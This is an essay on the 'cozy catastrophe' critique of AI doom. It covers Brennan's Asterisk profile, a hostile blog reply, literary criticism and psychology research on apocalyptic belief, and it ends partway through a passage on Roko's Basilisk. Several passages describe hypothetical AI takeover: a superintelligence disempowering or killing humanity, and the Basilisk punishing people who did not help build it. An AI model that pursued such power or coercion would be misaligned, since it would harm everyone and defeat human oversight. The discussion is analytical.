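# The "cozy catastrophe" critique of AI doom: is fear of a future AI disaster an escape from present problems?

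## What is a cozy catastrophe, and who said it of AI doom?

Some critics say the fear of an AI catastrophe is comfortable because it gives people a dramatic, distant disaster to think about and excuses them from dealing with nearer, duller problems they could do something about.

By June 2026 the complaint had a name, "cozy catastrophe". Literary critics had long used the term for a kind of British disaster novel in which the world ends but the central characters live rather well. The writer Ozy Brennan used it in a magazine profile of people who expect AI to kill everyone soon and are calm about it. Velcro City then used it as an accusation in a hostile reply, *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*. The exchange is small, and neither piece is research. But the two writers meant rather different things by the term, and much of the wider argument about whether fear of AI is an escape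 depends on that difference.

### The terms of the dispute

*AI doom* means that advanced AI either wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it, so that people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. Thelot lays out the usual steps in *the ai apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech platform. In this scenario, current systems are about as smart as people with doctorates, and at some point someone builds one smarter than the smartest human. That moment (the "Singularity") leads to an "intelligence explosion", and the new systems far surpass their makers. The usual reason for expecting an explosion is that a machine good enough at designing machines could design its own successor, which could design a better one, and so on. Optimists expect the same steps to end in abundance, so a critic who sees one outcome as an escape will often see the other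 that way too.

The bleakest widely circulated version of AI doom is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title nearly sums up its thesis. In Arc magazine's summary, all humans will almost certainly die soon, and computers will cover the earth with data centers and boil the oceans. As Yudkowsky once put it, the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, meaning work on the most advanced AI.

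A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to such an outcome. Arc reports that Yudkowsky's is 99.5 percent and Soares's is "above 95 percent". These are degrees of belief, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. Two people who both say 10 percent may also have different outcomes and deadlines in mind.

*Existential risk* is a broader idea that covers any risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 paper. According to Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026), he was thinking of engineered plagues and autonomous weapons as well as malevolent AI. People now use the word "existential" much more loosely, and the newsletter's example is a *Guardian* opinion piece about cosmetic surgery among Hollywood stars.

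People who think AI doom is likely are called "doomers", a label that is often hostile, though some of them use it themselves. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, describes a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts who think AI "could get so good it could be bad". The interviewees include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. A theory of why "doomers" hold their beliefs has to cover these people too, not only the younger staff of small nonprofits.

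*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, written by a self-described skeptic, gives a long list: "AI psychosis" (delusions that take hold or deepen in conversation with a chatbot), disinformation, sexual images of real people faked without their consent, lost work, court filings that cite invented cases, and faulty facial recognition. *Present problems* are a wider set, including ones that have little to do with AI, such as poverty and climate change. The distinction is useful because accusing fear of AI doom of drawing attention from deepfakes is different from accusing it of drawing attention from poverty, and evidence for one accusation doesn't necessarily support the other.

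Two research communities work on these concerns. *AI safety* researchers work mostly on loss of control and catastrophe, while *AI ethics* researchers work mostly on present harms and on the power of those who build and deploy the systems. Many researchers do both, but the two communities do quarrel in public. *AI Risks*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes "battles among deeply divided factions", with some people concerned about far-future risks that "sound like science fiction", some alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake generators are doing now, and some thinking of revenue.

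### Aldiss, Wyndham and the good time

Brian Aldiss, a British science fiction novelist and historian of the genre, coined "cosy catastrophe" in *Billion Year Spree* (1973). He was describing what SF Encyclopedia's *Cosy Catastrophe* (2020) calls the "supposedly comforting ambience" of disaster tales by British writers like John Wyndham. In Aldiss's own formulation, which Velcro City quotes, the hero should have "a pretty good time" (a girl, cars for the taking and free suites at the Savoy, a grand London hotel) while everyone else is dying off.

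The standard example of what Aldiss meant is Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951). Almost everyone on earth watches a display of green lights in the sky and wakes up blind. Bill Masen can still see because he was in hospital with bandages over his eyes. Triffids, tall venomous plants that can walk and that people had been farming for their oil, begin to prey on the blind. Masen wanders through London and meets a novelist named Josella Playton. They take over a luxury flat whose owners are gone, and she comes to dinner there in an evening gown and jewels.

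In her essay *Who Reads Cosy Catastrophes?* (2009), the novelist and critic Jo Walton explained the genre's appeal in terms of class. She observed that in the typical book the disaster is quick and the author does not dwell on it, the survivors are middle class and have seldom lost anyone dear to them, and the working class has disappeared. She connected this with Britain after the Second World War, when a new political settlement gave working people a standing that some of the middle class found hard to accept. The novels let such readers imagine a country with only their own sort of person left in it, and nobody to blame for the loss of the rest. On Walton's account, this pleased them more than the free hotel suite.

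Other readers of Wyndham have disputed the label. The critic L. J. Hurst pointed out that Masen sees several murders and suicides and is often in mortal danger himself. Early on, a newly blind hospital doctor throws himself from a high window after finding that the telephone is dead. Margaret Atwood, introducing Wyndham's novel *Chocky*, objected that one might as well call the Second World War cozy because not everyone died in it; Wyndham had served in that war. The entry in SF Encyclopedia partly agrees with these critics. It notes that much later work has stressed the "ambiguities and darknesses" in Wyndham, and keeps the term mainly as a convenient label for a period when British readers, and later the viewers of the television series *Survivors* (1975–1977), looked for certain comforts, "whether or not they found what they were looking for".

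Aldiss was making a critic's quip about the mood of some novels. The encyclopedia calls it an "impulsive insight", and he didn't base it on any study of what readers felt. When people began applying the phrase to AI, it was still a guess about what comforts people, and specialists already thought it too simple for the books it was coined for.

### Brennan's calm believers

Brennan's profile ran in Issue 14 of the quarterly *Asterisk*, which was out by June 2026. The team that runs the Effective Altruism Forum shares the magazine's contents there. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. The issue's theme was risk. In their introduction, *Risk-Adjusted Return*, the editors remark that people who expect humanity to last only a few more years are mostly "surprisingly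 well-adjusted", and ask what helps them stay sane.

In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy Brennan announced an article about people who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon "and who are chill about it". Because the article is about calm people, it is poor evidence of how common calm is among people who fear AI doom, but better evidence of what calm people tell themselves.

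Much of that is about death in general. Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, told Brennan that he was born with one terminal condition, aging, later acquired a second, multiple sclerosis, and now has a third, AI. He does not worry much about degenerating from the disease because he is fairly sure AI will kill him first, just as he used not to worry much about old age because he expected the disease to kill him first. Brennan, who has another 47 years according to an actuarial table, objected that it would be upsetting to learn that the number was five. The interviewees thought this naive, since a car accident, cancer or nuclear war could have taken those 47 years anyway. They did not deny that the odds matter, but argued that people who have always lived with the possibility of an early death already have the means to live with a higher chance of it, so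 AI risk is a much worse version of a familiar problem.

The word "cozy" appears in another passage of the profile, one that Velcro City reproduces. In it, Brennan compares AI doom with the apocalypses of history. People living through those could expect hunger, rape, the deaths of their children, and a slow death from smallpox, plague or an infected wound. By contrast, the AI apocalypse takes place among "wealth and relative peace and technological marvels". Brennan then passes on advice from an interviewee named Duleba to enjoy the hot showers, the delicious food and the escape rooms.

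Brennan is calling the wait cozy, comparing the material conditions in which some people anticipate the end with those in which earlier people met theirs. The passage does not say that picturing extinction feels nice, and Brennan's own reaction to the thought of five remaining years suggests the opposite. Brennan also limits the remark to those "with the slack to be worried about it", conceding that plenty of people living through the same years have no such slack, so the profile already contains half the argument of a critic who says AI doom is a worry for the comfortable.

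Not every reader found the interviewees' outlook soothing. One commenter under Brennan's announcement could not sympathize with it at all, saying that when a good part of your life is the thought that people will remember your work after you die, an apocalypse that wipes out both the work and the people is nasty to contemplate.

### The reply on Velcro City

The reply dates from June 2026, according to the monthly archive of Velcro City (2026). Its writer says it was hard not to read the profile as parody, grants that Brennan probably meant to humanize the interviewees, and then harshly criticizes them on several counts.

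The blogger's first objection concerns money. "Doomerism", the blogger concludes, is "a pretty decent line of work to be in". Most of the people in the profile work in AI safety, which the blogger calls a dubious field, and the blogger argues that they can be calm because they don't suffer the technology's more immediate consequences, which anyone can observe and measure. The quotations suit this argument. Ben Woden, operations manager at Pivotal Research, a fellowship program for AI researchers, says he would prefer to die fighting, by which he means carrying on with his job. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, recommends the good whiskey and the good wine, and Duleba has become less careful with money.

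These quotations are telling, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The blogger gives no figures for anyone's pay. Duleba's full remark is about having some money to spend after being very careful with it in the past, which a thrifty person in any job might say after bad news from a doctor. The quotations also don't show whether people believe in AI doom because it pays them or took the job because they already believed.

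In the harshest passage, the blogger calls these people "overgrown children performing a fear they don't really feel" and says they cannot feel it because nothing has ever scared them enough to teach them what fear is like. The blogger compares their work to funding a think tank against the horror villains Pennywise and Freddy Krueger. The claim is hard to apply to everyone in the profile, since Gray is living with a degenerative disease of the nervous system. It is also hard to reconcile with the blogger's remark a few lines earlier that people in similar comfort would probably have been just as calm before almost any known collapse of civilization. That remark seems plausible, but if so, their calm is no sign that the disaster is imaginary, and it is weak evidence that they do not believe in it.

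The blogger then draws a comparison with the fossil fuel business, where some people accept that global warming is happening but have persuaded themselves that the only way through it is to burn the remaining fuel. The comparison would fit a company that builds ever stronger AI and argues that somebody dangerous will build it otherwise. It does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the work stopped, and the quotations in the reply do not show that it fits the nonprofit staff in the profile. The blogger adds that the comparison is too generous to AI doom, since global warming is perhaps the best-established threat to human flourishing, while runaway superintelligence is "a hackneyed sci-fi plot" promoted by "the Engineer's Disease" (roughly, the conviction of technical people that their expertise carries over to everything). Here the blogger comes closest to disputing the risk on its merits,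 but asserts the point without arguing for it. A fuller argument could start from the large difference in scientific standing between the two threats.

Finally, the blogger considers people truly afraid if they go to town-hall meetings to stop the construction of a data center in their neighborhood. The blogger writes, "When you're genuinely scared of something, you'll do what isn't comfortable." This has some force as a rough test of sincerity, and we would need evidence about how people who expect AI doom behave to know whether they pass it. But the neighbors of a planned data center may fear the noise, the demand on water or the electricity bill, none of which is what Gray or Yudkowsky fears. They can also go to a meeting with a date and a vote, while someone who fears that a laboratory somewhere will build something uncontrollable has no such meeting, and so has fewer chances to do the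 kind of uncomfortable thing the blogger is looking for.

### How well does the analogy hold?

Taken literally, Aldiss's definition fits AI doom badly, although the blogger thinks it makes the label "more fitting" than Brennan may have realized. Aldiss's hero survives, and he can stay at the Savoy for free because the other guests are dead. In AI doom as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the believer and the believer's children die along with everyone else, so no one is left to enjoy the free suites or cars. The middle-class fantasy that Walton describes doesn't fit either, since a disaster that kills everyone can't clear away the wrong sort of people and leave the right sort.

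Any pleasures come before the disaster. Duleba spends savings that may never be needed for old age. An interviewee leaves a heavy-metal festival thinking that if this was the last one, it was good to have been there. Gray describes one fear crowding out another. These are familiar consolations, but they belong to people who think they have had bad news, and they can also be found in hospices. Perhaps the only similar scene in Wyndham is Masen's dinner with Josella in the borrowed flat, a last evening of luxury before things get worse, though even they expect to be alive the next week.

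The comparison fits better with Aldiss's readers than with his hero. Someone reading *The Day of the Triffids* in 1951 could enjoy the end of London from a warm room, at no personal risk, and people now read AI scenarios in similar comfort. This version of the critique is more plausible because it assumes only that people enjoy contemplating disasters that aren't currently happening to them. But readers of *Triffids* knew it was a novel, while people who put the probability of doom at 95 percent think they are reading something closer to a forecast. Whether people can enjoy a forecast of their own death the way they enjoy a novel is a psychological question that the analogy can't settle.

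Some AI futures look more like Wyndham's. Disempowerment can leave people alive, perhaps some of them in comfort, and in a number of scenarios short of doom a rich minority lives well while others lose their livelihoods. One interviewee in the passages Velcro City quotes has such a future in mind when he says the aim is not to be rich in "the cyberpunk future" but to have options in any future. That comes closer to the man at the Savoy than anything else in the exchange. AI utopia comes closer still, because its believers expect both to live through the great change and to profit from it, so Aldiss's joke may apply best to the optimists.

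### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AI doom a cozy catastrophe may be making any of four claims, and most critics switch between them without saying so.

The *comfort claim* is that imagining AI doom, or AI utopia, is psychologically pleasant or soothing. Studies of how people feel when they think about such futures could support or refute it. People's living conditions don't settle it, because someone can live comfortably and still be miserable about the future, and a person in real hardship can find the thought of everything ending restful.

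According to the *sincerity claim*, people who say they fear AI doom do not really feel or believe it. These are separate charges, since people can believe something without feeling much about it, as many do about their own deaths. The blogger who wrote of performing a fear was questioning the feeling. A reader commenting under Brennan's announcement more politely questioned the belief, asking whether the rather mundane changes these people had made to their lives show that they truly hold the timelines they state. The sincerity claim is also somewhat in tension with the comfort claim, because the belief can soothe people in the way a religious belief might only if they hold it. If nobody does, the pleasure must be more like that of a horror film, as the references to Pennywise and Freddy Krueger suggest.

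The *distraction claim* is that attention to AI doom reduces attention to present harms or problems. Showing that campaigners are comfortable or insincere would not establish this, because a sincere, miserable campaigner could still draw money and news coverage away from facial recognition, while a cheerful, insincere one might have no effect on anyone's priorities. The evidence has to come from what readers, legislators and funders do. The accusation is some years older than the Velcro City post. In June 2023, Asterisk's editors were already insisting in *Why Worry?* that their AI issue was anything but "a distraction", and that they were worried about privacy, inequality and jobs as well as the end of life on earth. Their statement shows what they cared about, but not where their readers' attention went.

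The fourth is the *discrediting inference*: people have a non-rational motive to believe this, so it is probably false, or at least safe to ignore. The blogger makes this inference openly, writing that on existential risk there is more comfort in the "all-too-human sophomoric idiocy of these people" than in "any amount of more grounded argument". The blogger also calls rationalism (the intellectual movement, centered on the website LessWrong, from which much of the worry about AI came) a religion whose followers flatter themselves that it is a philosophy. People often use comparisons with religion to make the discrediting inference. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reports that modern beliefs in a technological apocalypse have psychological effects on believers "remarkably similar" to those of Christian millenarian movements, which expected the end of the present age. Even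 if that is right, it is a finding about believers, and someone would still have to explain how it bears on what a machine will do.

A critic can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A psychologist might find that the idea of AI doom comforts people and conclude nothing about its probability. An AI ethics researcher might think the fear sincere, distressing and even reasonable, and still object to how much attention it receives. The Velcro City post contains the comfort claim, the sincerity claim and the discrediting inference within a page, and its remark about people at a safe distance from the immediate consequences of AI hints at the distraction claim. Brennan asserts only a version of the comfort claim, that those with the leisure to fear AI doom wait in comfort by the standards of anyone who has lived through an apocalypse.

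## Why might imagining the end of the world be comforting?

Critics and scholars of religion have proposed several ways that imagining a catastrophe could comfort people, mostly with nuclear war or the Book of Revelation in mind. Psychologists have tested parts of some of these ideas, mostly on threats other than AI.

### Sontag, Kermode and Johnson

In "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), Susan Sontag argued that the science fiction films of the 1950s were about disaster and hardly about science. She thought they reflected a real fear that people might all die together, rather than individually, at any moment and almost without warning. A 2010 appreciation of her film criticism in The Other Journal quotes her verdict that the imagery of disaster was "the emblem of an inadequate response" to such terrors, and her complaint that the films "inculcate a strange apathy" about radiation and contamination.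 *Media MA student reflects on media spectacle and crisis*, a post on the SOAS University of London blog, cites a related warning that fantasy can inure an audience to the unbearable by making it seem normal.

Sontag argued that people wanted soothing because the danger of the bomb was real and too large to take in. A critic who applies her argument to fear of AI can explain why people respond badly to a threat, but this does little to show that there is no threat.

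The British literary critic Frank Kermode was lecturing on the same subject that year. In *The Sense of an Ending*, Kermode (1967) started from the fact that people live and die in the middle of history, without seeing the world begin or end. To make sense of their short lives, they invent stories that supply both. An imagined end shows what all the earlier events were leading to, as the last chapter of a novel does. People still fear the end, he wrote, and it is "a figure for their own deaths", but they are consoled by the shape it gives to history.

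Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago Divinity School, wrote specifically about AI in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026). The title comes from an Arthur C. Clarke story of the early 1960s in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious. One researcher asks whether the new mind will be friendly. Another answers, "with a certain grim satisfaction", that it will break things, as a baby does, and by the end of the story humanity is extinct. Johnson found the same phrase in the philosopher Jerry L. Walls's description of how some Christian dispensationalists (Protestants who divide history into eras and expect the last one soon) greet signs that their predictions are coming true.

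Johnson explains the satisfaction in terms of power. In the Religion News Service version of his essay, he writes that talk of the end reassures some believers because it testifies to God's power, and they feel stronger for being on the side of someone who could destroy the world. He thinks visions of an AI apocalypse work in a similar way. They make the technology seem mighty and inevitable, and some people conclude that they are the right ones to control it. One of his examples is Amazon's Super Bowl commercial for its Alexa+ assistant, in which Chris Hemsworth worries that Alexa+ will murder him and viewers watch it do so in several ways. Johnson adds that both kinds of prophecy tend to contain an "if", since people may escape the destruction if they are faithful, and humanity may survive AI if it gets AI to share human values.

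This is a good description of someone who warns about AI while building it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares much less well, because the "if" in their title concerns whether anyone should build it at all, and they don't want to side with anyone who does. Johnson cites the science writer Adam Becker, who thinks their book still feeds the same fantasy of technological salvation that chief executives preach. Even if Becker is right about the book's effect on the public, that wouldn't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares feel reassured. Johnson argues from the resemblance between two ways of talking. To test his idea, one would have to ask people who expect AI doom whether the machine's imagined power makes them feel stronger or weaker.

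### A questionnaire about the end of the world

The most useful data so far concern belief in the end of the world in general. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Matthew Billet and colleagues (2026) ran six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in Canada and the United States, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. They preregistered the survey, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end within their lifetime.

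The pilot studies produced a 25-item questionnaire with five dimensions: how close the end feels, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these dimensions proved distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

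In the main survey, the psychologists randomly assigned each participant to read about one category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending 10 percent of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in perceived severity and about 16 percent of the variation in tolerance. That is a fair amount for one set of beliefs, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

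AI appeared only in the technological category, alongside disinformation, and if the groups were of equal size, only about 280 people read about that category. The survey also didn't measure comfort. An earlier abstract by Billet and colleagues mentions the hypothesis that beliefs about the end lead to anything "from passive comfort to revolutionary violence", but the survey comes closer to measuring the violence, since it included a question about overthrowing the government. The item on whether the end will be good or bad records a judgment about the event, and someone who expects a terrible end could still find it restful to think about.

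### One fear in place of many

Matthew Gray told Brennan that fear of AI had partly displaced his fear of multiple sclerosis. This is a small example of one proposed mechanism, in which a single large threat takes the place of many smaller ones. In *Embracing Apocalypse*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2026) describes a similar shift in political vocabulary, where words like "collapse" and "polycrisis" have replaced words like "environment" and "peace", which at least gave people somewhere to start. In the University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity*, researchers interpret their own survey along these lines, suggesting that respondents who feared for humanity were probably expressing a wider loss of faith in progress, growth and technical fixes rather than a considered estimate of particular risks.

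The psychological theory of compensatory control could explain why such a trade might be a relief. According to the theory, people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for order elsewhere, and believing that the world is orderly or predictable restores some of their sense of control. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* reports evidence that people who experienced a loss of control became more inclined to believe that the future can be foreseen, and that this belief made people feel more in control.

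Those studies dealt with psychic powers, not AI. Still, a confident forecast of doom might also give people a sense of control, particularly if it comes with a date or a percentage. Kermode lists ten different years between 195 and 1666 in which someone had calculated that the world would end, and being 95 percent sure of an outcome removes much of the uncertainty about the future. An experimenter could make some participants feel powerless and test whether they then find a confident AI forecast more persuasive than other participants do. The comfort claim also requires that people who accept the forecast feel more in control afterwards and worry less about rent, illness or the climate.

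Research on conspiracy theories gives some reason to doubt that next step. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* sets out the view that such theories make people feel secure by reducing uncertainty. But it also cites Hart and Graether (2018), who proposed that a low sense of control might drive people toward conspiracy theories and found that stronger believers tend to see the world as more dangerous. People may adopt a frightening belief to feel safe and then find that it frightens them, or they may have been frightened to begin with. In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill pointed out that a correlation between distress and belief doesn't show which causes which. They therefore designed a study that followed people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom over time and tested for effects in both directions.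 A serious test of the comfort claim would need a similar study of people who come to fear AI.

### A plot and a part to play

Kermode argues that the relief comes from having a story. His best evidence is that people keep the story even when the predicted end fails to arrive. They say that someone made an arithmetic error or counted from the wrong event, and they set a new date. When the year 1000 passed quietly, some proposed counting from Christ's death instead of his birth, which moved the date to 1033. Kermode took this as a sign that people need the pattern more than they need any particular prediction.

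A reviewer in The Spectator (1967) wondered whether Kermode had made "too huge a jump" from the desire for apocalypse, which some people have, to a supposedly universal need for beginnings, middles and ends. The reviewer asked whether a modern person could just relax into the present, as the poet Gary Snyder sometimes seems to. If only some people need a plot on this scale, Kermode has explained why some people might be drawn to AI doom, but not how many.

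In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe both that their own actions matter in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. His survey data fit this fairly well, since participants who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk. They also supported more extreme action against the risks, which puzzled the researchers. StudyFinds reports that this result held when the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible explanation is that these people expect a good ending only if somebody fights for it.

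People who work on AI safety can certainly see themselves as having a part. Ben Woden, who would prefer to die fighting, plainly does. But AI doom as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it has no utopia afterwards, and Petrova notes that the nonreligious participants in Billet's survey, who did not expect God to step in, did not see the end as a good thing. (Those who think AI could bring either ruin or abundance do have something to hope for, and the comforts of that hope are a subject of their own.)

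Experiments reported by PsyPost help explain why people care about what comes after the end. The researchers found that belief in an immortal soul makes people more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. In one experiment with 80 participants, they prompted some believers to think about symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's children, work or culture. These believers were less likely than unprompted believers to agree with an article about the end of the world. People seem to accept the end more easily when they expect to outlast it, but less easily when they have just been thinking about what they would leave behind. This fits with the commenter under Brennan's announcement who had hoped to be remembered. The experiments did not use AI scenarios, but a machine that kills everyone would remove the consolation of being remembered more thoroughly than most disasters.

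### Distant and abstract dangers

Critics often say that AI doom is easy to contemplate because it is far away. Psychologists call this kind of remoteness psychological distance. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people picture an event more abstractly the further away it is in time or space, the less likely it is, and the less the people affected resemble them. For example, people think of a flood centuries away as a general idea, but they think of a flood due tomorrow in details such as a soaked carpet. The "strange apathy" Sontag described may be partly due to this distance, since her audiences watched the destruction of cities that were still standing when they left the cinema.

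According to DW, the end of the world feels "distant and abstract" to most people, while about a third of Americans experience it as personal and imminent. In Billet's survey, people who thought the end was near rated global risks as more severe, and Billet says they fear those risks more than other people do. If the apocalypse is comforting because it feels distant, it should comfort mainly people who don't expect it soon, unlike Brennan's interviewees, who expect it within years.

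A critic could reply that a danger can be expected soon and still feel abstract. Nobody has met a superintelligence, and the usual account of what it would do is vague, whereas most people who worry about cancer have known someone who died of it. This reply is reasonable and testable. Researchers could give participants the same AI scenario with different dates and different amounts of concrete detail about who dies and how, then measure fear and willingness to act. If the critic is right, a near date should make little difference while the story stays vague, and concrete detail should make the thought much less comfortable.

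### Does inevitability remove duties?

Rushkoff describes the appeal of giving up more openly than most. He was about to fly to California to speak to activists about averting apocalypse when a relative went into the hospital to die. At first he resented the long nights at her bedside, where he could do nothing, but he came to feel that he was more useful sitting with her than he had ever been as a campaigner. He now regards the collapse of civilization as inevitable and recommends treating civilization as one would a dying patient. He argues that if there is no guaranteed future to plan for, our actions themselves matter more than their results.

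He is writing about a general collapse, with AI at most a small part of it, and he has found relief in the thought. He no longer feels he needs a strategy, but he still sees many obligations. He wants people to meet their neighbors, check on the elderly after extreme weather and consider what lives to offer children who may not reach adulthood. He also accuses his former allies of escapism. He calls strategy a "psychological defense mechanism" that lets activists look away from a suffering neighbor while they plan to save a million hypothetical people, and he names effective altruism as an example. He has accepted doom and accuses those trying to prevent it of hiding from the present, but critics of AI doom would say much the same of him. Both accusations are easy to make because almost any response to a large threat leaves something else undone.

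Billet and colleagues have better evidence on whether expecting the end makes people passive, and the answer depends on who they think will cause it. Participants who thought God or another supernatural force would end the world were less willing to support extreme action against global risks. Those who thought the end was near were more willing, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports the same of people who thought humans were causing it. People who believe in AI doom generally expect humans to cause it soon, so on this evidence they should be among those more willing to support extreme action. However, the researchers only recorded what people said they would support, and the survey was observational, so something else may explain both the beliefs and the answers.

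*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes mixed, and describes a study in which young evangelical students saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as outright destruction. Billet has said that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to do anything about the climate. If so, inaction is poor evidence of comfort, because people may fail to act when they have lost hope as well as when they are content and have stopped caring. Showing that inevitability comforts people therefore requires measuring how they feel as well as whether they act.

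### The few who know

The last proposed comfort is the pleasure of being one of the few who understand what is happening. Kermode noticed that people who imagine the end tend to imagine themselves looking back on it, as "a small, humble elect", and that every age regards its own crisis as "more worrying, more interesting than other crises". Scholars do this too. The critic Erich Auerbach, for example, believed that European civilization was nearing its end and that its true character could be seen only from his own moment. Kermode doubted that the nuclear threat made this feeling special, since people who saw armies in the sky had felt it too.

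The satisfaction of Clarke's researcher is probably another such comfort. He is about to die with everyone else, but he was the one who knew the answer. Some people who were laughed at for predicting rapid progress in AI plausibly feel a little of this now, but it is much harder to show that the feeling keeps them believing. If it does, the belief should become somewhat less appealing as it spreads, and it should appeal more to people who care more about standing out. Expecting the end of the world doesn't set someone apart much in a country where nearly a third of people expect it, so any status must come from the AI version in particular, with its vocabulary and technical arguments. None of the psychological work described here tested this idea, on AI or on anything else.

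### When the thought brings dread

Some research points the other way. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reports two studies of how people's general beliefs about the world affect how they respond to hardship. People who saw the world as safe, improvable, just and inclined to heal were less likely to become anxious or depressed after very bad experiences. Those who saw it as dangerous, hard to improve, unfair and prone to decay struggled for longer. Expecting AI to kill everyone is a much narrower belief, but anyone it leads to see the world in general as dangerous and in decline would seem to lose that protection.

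Religious believers can suffer too, even though their apocalypse includes a rescue. In 2023 Kathryn Post reported for Religion News Service on people raised on stories of the rapture, in which the faithful vanish into heaven and everyone else stays behind to face the horrors. For some, the stories led to lifelong panic and anxiety. Erik Davis, who writes Burning Shore, thinks dread is the natural reaction to existential risk, and that just thinking about such risks can severely distress people. He compares taking them seriously to having a red-hot iron ball in the throat that one can neither swallow nor spit out.

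Dread and comfort can also follow one another in the same person, which makes a single survey hard to interpret. Research on religion has faced the same difficulty. *Faith after an Earthquake* describes laboratory studies in which reminders of suffering, danger and death made religious faith more appealing. The researchers took this as preliminary support for the idea that people turn to religion for comfort. But people who seek comfort in a belief may not find it, so the researchers also compared people's religion and how healthy they felt before and after the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand.

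None of the studies described here made that kind of comparison among people who fear AI. Imagining the end could well comfort some of them, most plausibly those who feel they have a part to play and expect something good to come afterwards. We can't tell how many from samples of churchgoers, students and believers in precognition.

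## Do people who expect AI catastrophe feel and act as if they believe it?

The blogger at Velcro City judged the people in Brennan's profile largely by their tone. The philosopher Neil Levy offers something closer to a test in *Dreaming of the End of the World*. He thinks people often engage in make-believe about the real world, becoming absorbed in a claim that they may even say they believe. The two signs he looks for are that weak evidence satisfies them and that their behavior doesn't change.

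### Levy's two signs

His example of the first sign is *Ancient Aliens*, a History Channel series. Someone who can't see offhand how the Egyptians built the pyramids, and concludes that aliens did it, can't care much whether the theory is true. His example of the second is an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one person in seven around the world reported believing that the end was near, and 8 percent named that December, when the Mayan calendar resets. Few of them seem to have lost any sleep, made sure to visit their loved ones, or taken out large loans they never expected to repay.

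Levy contrasts them with climate scientists who predict catastrophe. These scientists hold their evidence to an unusually high standard because well-funded skeptics are looking for mistakes, and they show their belief by worrying about the future or deciding not to have children. So he doubts that a human taste for apocalypse explains their views. He is more tentative about AI. He writes that some people who embrace p(doom) probably enjoy it without believing it, and that it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts are true believers responding to good evidence.

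How people act is evidence of what they believe, but it needs careful interpretation, because what a belief gives people reason to do depends on how strong it is and whether it comes with a date. The Mayan apocalypse had a date, so a believer could have borrowed money without expecting to repay it. Hinton, by contrast, has put the odds of human extinction from AI at roughly 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. Anyone who agrees with him still has good reason to save for retirement, since his estimate leaves at least an 80 percent chance that humanity survives that period.

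How much people should change their lives depends on how likely they think doom is. As a rough calculation, suppose Brennan has 47 years left unless AI kills everyone, which will happen either ten years from now or never. At a 20 percent chance of doom, Brennan can expect about 40 more years on average (0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 10). At 95 percent, the figure falls to about 12. Someone who believes the lower estimate should live much as before, perhaps with a few more holidays, while someone who believes the higher one has good reason to stop saving. Levy's second sign is therefore weak evidence about people with moderate estimates, who may believe what they say and still behave like everyone else.

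### Weak evidence and real fear

The anthropologist Beth Singler has observed reactions to AI in several settings, and some resemble Levy's make-believe. In October 2018 Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. People on Twitter responded with declarations of fear, jokes, and references to Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. The video was poor evidence that machines will exterminate us, and much of the fear was partly parody.

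Singler also read LessWrong, where people discuss AI at much greater length and more philosophically. Her main example there was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human flourishing would have reason to punish people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Reading the argument would therefore put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

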